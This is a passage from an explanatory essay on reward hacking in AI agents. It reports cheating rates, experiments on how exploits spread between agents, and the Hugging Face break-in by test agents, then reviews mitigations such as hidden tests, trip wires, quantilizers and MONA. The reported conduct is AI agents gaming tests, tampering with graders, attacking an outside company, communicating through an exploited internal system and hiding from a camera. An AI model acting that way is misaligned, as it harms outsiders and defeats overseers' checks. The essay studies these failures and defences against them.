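Both place Claude Opus 5.5 far below the other two, but they rank those two in opposite order. The tracker's figures are lower for all three, which does not mean that Gray Swan found agents more honest. Fakti.bg describes reward hacking only in general terms, as optimizing a score without completing the task, and does not explain how Gray Swan decides that it has occurred. One hack in 25 single attempts would be 4%, so a figure of 0.8% must come from repeated attempts or a graded score.

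AISI measures the share of complete test runs in which an automated monitor detects an attempt to cheat. Its tasks require models to hack, but only permitted targets. All five models in its analysis attempted to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

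The choice of denominator can change a reported cheating rate as much as the definition of cheating does. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. If an agent attempts 100 tasks and solves 50, 30 of them by copying the answer, it has cheated in 60% of its successes but 30% of its attempts.

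These differences also make it hard to say whether more capable models cheat more often, although the methods have clearly become more sophisticated. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer of the planted clues than newer models and followed fewer of those they discovered. AISI found no clear trend with capability. Rogero lists studies that point both ways, including one in which the more capable models hacked less overall.

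### How exploits spread between agents

Developers increasingly have many agents work together, so an exploit that one agent finds may spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

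In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted or rejected each submission. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. These results come from several experiments with somewhat different set-ups.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
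| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record with only honest work | 4% |
| Record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record with an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Cheating in the first round seems to have come mainly from an instruction that emphasized the score, so the 33% figure does not show that joining a team makes agents cheat. The team instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents saw this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record without the sentence.

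The effect of seeing a cheat is much stronger evidence that cheating spreads. Vaid changed only the label on the cheating code, and agents copied the code far more often when it was labelled "accepted". The label may have acted as permission. Agents often cited it in their reasoning, although the controlled comparison is better evidence of its effect.

Many agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected, so permission cannot fully explain the copying. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat also showed agents a way to pass it. Unlike a low-scoring candidate in a genetic algorithm, a rejected program in a shared record can easily have descendants, because other agents can read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

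No model's weights changed in these experiments, so they concern search within a task. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the model still being able to read the earlier conversation.

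Vaid also put 256 agents in a network where each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. None of the submissions carried an "accepted" label. On one problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the problem.

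Warnings helped most when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

An accepted cheat made cheating more common in every OpenAI model in the study and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, though, and cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The experiments also covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They show that exploits can spread quickly under these conditions, but they do not measure how often a first cheat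 appears in ordinary use.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a hacking challenge that OpenAI had set as part of pre-release testing, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards, so the incident does not show how a public version of either would behave.

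The challenge came from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and Hugging Face was not part of the task. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agents were looking for ExploitGym solutions, and investigators believe they chose Hugging Face because it might hold useful information. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an earlier case in which the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

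Rogero gives a similar account, in which the agents attacked Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their tests. Both accounts present this aim as an inference.

Rogero also describes the attacks as coordinated. In Vaid's experiments, one agent's exploit spread to others without any change in their weights, which suggests how agents might join in. But those agents copied a few lines of code on a programming problem, which is very different from joining an attack on another company.

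Earlier training may have contributed too. Rogero, citing a talk by two OpenAI employees, writes that OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before a crash revealed it in early July. OpenAI closed the gaps and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to use the same system to communicate. Rogero argues that training had reinforced cooperation in finding exploits.

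This is plausible, and OpenAI identified reward hacking as a contributing factor in the incident. But we cannot tell from the sequence of events how much was due to training and how much to a difficult task with a tempting shortcut. Separating the two effects would require a comparison, like the one in Anthropic's study, with a similar model whose training had never rewarded the earlier exploits.

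## What unanticipated solutions imply for AI safety

Researchers often use exploits like these to support an argument about AI safety, which runs as follows:

1. Designers cannot list in advance every solution that a strong search may find.
2. Some of the solutions they miss score well and do harm.
3. Stronger searches find more of these harmful solutions.
4. Testing a system only for the failures its designers expect is therefore not enough to make it safe.

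In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave an early example of the problem. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but may not be able to identify every possible kind of damage. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, much as longer programs tend to have more bugs. They also acknowledged that developers could often correct simple systems without much harm.

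Lehman and colleagues connected their anecdotes to the same concern. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) added that careful scrutiny would catch less misbehaviour once systems had "situational awareness", which includes knowing when someone is testing them. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, went furthest in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It concluded from its experience with coding agents that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve.

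If some solutions that designers did not anticipate are harmful, testing only for expected failures can miss them, even when the search is weak. The tests could miss more harm if stronger searches find more of these solutions.

### Ruling out solutions without listing them

Nobody could list all the settings in the gait search, but designers can often rule out a whole class of bad solutions with one rule. For example, if a sorting test checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, it rejects every wrong answer, including those nobody imagined. The main difficulty is describing the goal precisely enough to check it.

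Stating what people want is easy for sorting and hard for cleaning an office. The Qwen Team argues that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out. It also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do, but this adds little here because designers can still check a particular program or accept only programs that are easy to check. The difficulty of stating what people want is a better reason to accept the premise.

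### How often the missed solutions do harm

Most of the exploits described so far were useless rather than harmful. Amodei and colleagues observe that a system that only gives recommendations can do only limited harm, while one that controls machinery can cause irreversible damage. They also expect unplanned side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

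The attack on Hugging Face shows that an unplanned strategy can harm outsiders. A few such cases are enough to show that some high-scoring solutions do harm, but not how often they do.

### Whether stronger searches find more exploits

A search can be stronger because it makes more attempts, takes on longer tasks or uses a more capable model, and the evidence differs for each.

More attempts seem to help models find exploits. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row. They could remember earlier games, and the environment included a planted way to read the answer. Models often needed several games to discover this exploit, and those that had used it once were much more likely to use it again.

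*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 longer projects, from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined features in ways the specification required. The team measured reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates. One agent, for example, wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became more severe.

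The same study found smaller gaps for more capable models, which seems to contradict the argument. But the hidden tests were also harder, so the gap partly measures competence. A weak model can fail them without exploiting anything, because it can't make features work together.

The low cheating rates of some recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are better evidence against a simple link between capability and cheating. They show that a capable model need not use the exploits it could find, but not that it finds fewer. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports this distinction between finding exploits and using them. In its training environment, hacking appeared only above a certain model size, in models that could also reason about what the evaluator would accept. Further training to follow instructions seemed to strengthen this ability, while safety behaviour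 partly suppressed its use. Similarly, Pan and colleagues saw ramp-blocking only in larger networks.

There is therefore good evidence that stronger searches can find more exploits, but not that stronger models will always use more of them.

### Whether repeated repair is enough

The Qwen Team's results are good evidence for repair. The team had removed later changes from each software project's history, since these could reveal the answer, and had cut off network access where the task did not need it, but agents still found shortcuts. The team then added an automated judge to screen out badly specified tasks and a monitor to watch each agent's actions. On three versions of SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing software, the rate of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

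In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) explain that such repairs require someone to notice the bad behaviour, find a fix that does not break the system, and replace the running version before serious damage occurs. They think these conditions usually hold today but may fail for systems whose strategies people cannot understand.

A repair can also block an exploit without stopping models from attempting it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested coding models in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems, by searching the project's history and then the rest of the file system. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut from training environments that leaked answers, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. If so, developers could prevent much of this cheating by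 closing leaks before training, and greater capability would not inevitably lead to it.

### What carries over from evolved creatures

The tall creatures that fell over in Karl Sims's simulations spread because they scored well, and reinforcement learning likewise strengthens whatever behavior scores well in a language model. Experiments directly confirm that this part of the evolutionary evidence applies to language models.

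However, language models and genetic algorithms start from very different points. A language model can usually restate its task, so it is more likely than a random string to begin with the intended solution, but it can also plan exploits that blind variation would rarely reach.

Some surprises in evolutionary systems depend on features that neural network training does not share. Lehman and colleagues describe "bloat", in which evolved programs fill up with code that does nothing. This code makes mutation and crossover less likely to damage the code that matters, so bloated programs leave more working offspring. Training that adjusts a single set of weights has no obvious equivalent.

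Evolved creatures show how selection can favour an exploit that nobody intended, but they are not evidence of how often language models will use such exploits or how much harm will result.

### Hidden tests and inspection

Designers can use hidden tests to judge a result separately from the score that guided the search. In the SpecBench experiments, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests under three search methods, but its pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower.

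*Multi-step SWE* (2026) addresses the risk that an agent could copy the answers to public tests. Its graders alter some of the tests, for example by changing account balances in tests of the Ethereum payment network, so that the correct answers are new. They deny the agent's code permission to read the answers or write the score, and they give zero if the tests fail to run. The designers also attacked their own graders during development, taking the adversarial attitude that Lehman and colleagues recommend.

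Such tests take work to write and can be wrong. They also lose their value if designers keep selecting the candidate that does best on them, because the hidden score then becomes part of the fitness function.

Inspection means checking how a candidate earned its score. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly, which is how Cully's team discovered the elbow gait. The Qwen Team's monitor examines an agent's commands, edits and network use. In one set of training runs, agents passed the tests 60% of the time overall, 72% when they had retrieved a finished solution, and 41% when they had tampered with the grading code. Agents may have tampered mainly when a task was going badly, so these figures do not measure the effect of tampering.

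People cannot read every record, so some researchers plant exploits and have a program monitor whether an agent uses them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in 89 command-line tasks. Amodei and colleagues proposed such "trip wires" in 2016, but warned that a capable agent might recognize the trap and use a less obvious exploit instead. Developers must also be careful about penalizing visible signs of cheating, because this can teach a system to conceal it.

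### Limits on optimization

Another approach is to search less hard. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities in the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if nobody has checked that apple.

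Under the exact definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution:

chance of choosing an action ≤ trusted probability / q

In the earlier worked example, one candidate in 10,000 triggered a fault that gave it a score of 6, although it was worth 0. If that mixture of candidates is the trusted distribution, a quantilizer gives these results:

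| Fraction chosen from (q) | Chance of picking the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 2.6 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 3.1 |
| Top 0.01% | almost 100% | about 0 |

Picking the best of 100,000 candidates was also worth about 0, so limiting the search helps here. But a designer would need to know how rare the fault was to tell that 0.1% was a good choice and 0.01% a disastrous one. The protection also weakens with repetition, since a 1% risk in each of 100 independent choices gives a 63% chance of at least one exploit. "Embedded Agency" raises the further problem of where a trusted distribution would come from.

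Developers more often penalize a model for moving away from a trusted policy, usually the model they started with. Farquhar and colleagues object that the distance between two policies is not directly connected to danger, since a small change may be harmful and a large one harmless. It is also hard to judge how strong the penalty should be if nobody can detect the hacking. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

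All these limits restrict good solutions as well as bad ones. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects a "significant performance cost" from making agents optimize less strongly, and does not expect the benefits to justify it.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The robot considers many possible true rewards. It asks how likely the designer would have been to write the stated reward if each of them were correct, given the environment the designer had in mind, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

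P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot using a map with only roads and grass, and the robot later meets a pond. An ordinary robot would drive through it because the reward contains no penalty for ponds. But any such penalty would have led to the same behaviour on the original map, so its absence doesn't show that the designer considers ponds safe. A cautious robot therefore remains uncertain about ponds and drives around this one.

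*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking in experiments, and describes a version that asks the user about uncertain situations. The drawbacks are extra computation, questions that the user must answer, and opportunities that a cautious robot misses.

Inverse reward design also assumes that the stated reward works well in the environment for which the designer wrote it, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit. Sims's reward for average speed failed in its original environment, where tall creatures scored well by falling over. A system that relied on the assumption would have taken this as evidence that Sims wanted his creatures to fall over. The method therefore suits rewards that fail in new situations better than rewards that were faulty from the start.

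### Short-horizon optimization with human approval

Farquhar and colleagues designed a training method for exploits that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to reward later. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), strengthens an action only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be:

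ordinary reinforcement learning: immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval

Holland's bucket brigade was meant to pass credit back from a reward to the earlier steps that led to it. MONA is designed to block this, so training does not reinforce a step for setting up a later exploit. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

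In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its recorded reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. A model trained with MONA got less reward but wrote better programs, although both models received the same feedback.

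Another model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning nationality, then make decisions from the summaries. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the summaries still conveyed nationality indirectly, and the model scored higher than it could have without that information. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as was possible without using nationality.

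In the third test, an agent in a simulated grid was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that optimized over enough steps blocked the camera with a box so that they could score with two boxes, but the MONA agent did not.

The source of the approval was crucial. The hacking returned when the team based approval in the loan task on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. Overseers must therefore judge whether a step seems useful without seeing how it turns out.

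MONA does not prevent exploits that take only one step, such as writing code that returns the expected answer for each test. It removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour. The language-model experiments had only two steps each. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring.

### The cost of ruling out surprise

A MONA agent learns only plans whose value an overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to achieve this way. A quantilizer whose trusted distribution came from circuits that engineers normally draw would almost never pick anything like Adrian Thompson's tone discriminator. Both methods restrict rare discoveries along with rare exploits because they are meant for cases where nobody can tell the two apart.

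Restricting a search to familiar ideas can rule out useful discoveries, so it is worth doing only when people cannot reliably check an unfamiliar solution before it does harm. A computer can quickly confirm that no three of FunSearch's 512 points lie on a line, so restricting that search would have sacrificed a discovery for almost no gain in safety. Go also has an exact definition of winning. An unfamiliar plan for running a company has no such check, and it may do damage before anyone can judge it. Where a reliable check exists, designers can let the system search freely and control how its results are used.

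### Using search to find safety methods

The same freedom can help safety research, as it did in Google's search for better probes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a broader example, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

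Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closed half the gap to a perfect score on two of three benchmarks but made no progress on the other, it scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 1/3.

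Chen and colleagues used several of the remedies described above. The agents never saw the test examples, and the computer's operating system blocked their access to another benchmark. A monitor read the code for each method before the method was run. The team also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, which supports using several measures.

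The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. For all seven failures these ideas covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it.

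Although this search was free to try other approaches, 98% of its methods on sycophancy followed the same general approach, which came from earlier research. Two more runs accepted only methods that a language model judged novel. In separate simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The agents also exploited the metric used to score them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded those results. In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for the failure it addressed. But the monitors ran on the same model as the agents, so they may have shared some blind spots.

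In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on safety, compared with 72% for the released model. The search had been optimizing scores in the same kind of simulated conversation, so this result is weaker evidence than one from a hidden test.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated safety research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents detect, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They worry most about questions whose answers people cannot easily judge. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such questions and acknowledge that their results may not extend to those cases. Their agents could work only on failures that somebody had already recognized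 and found a way to measure.
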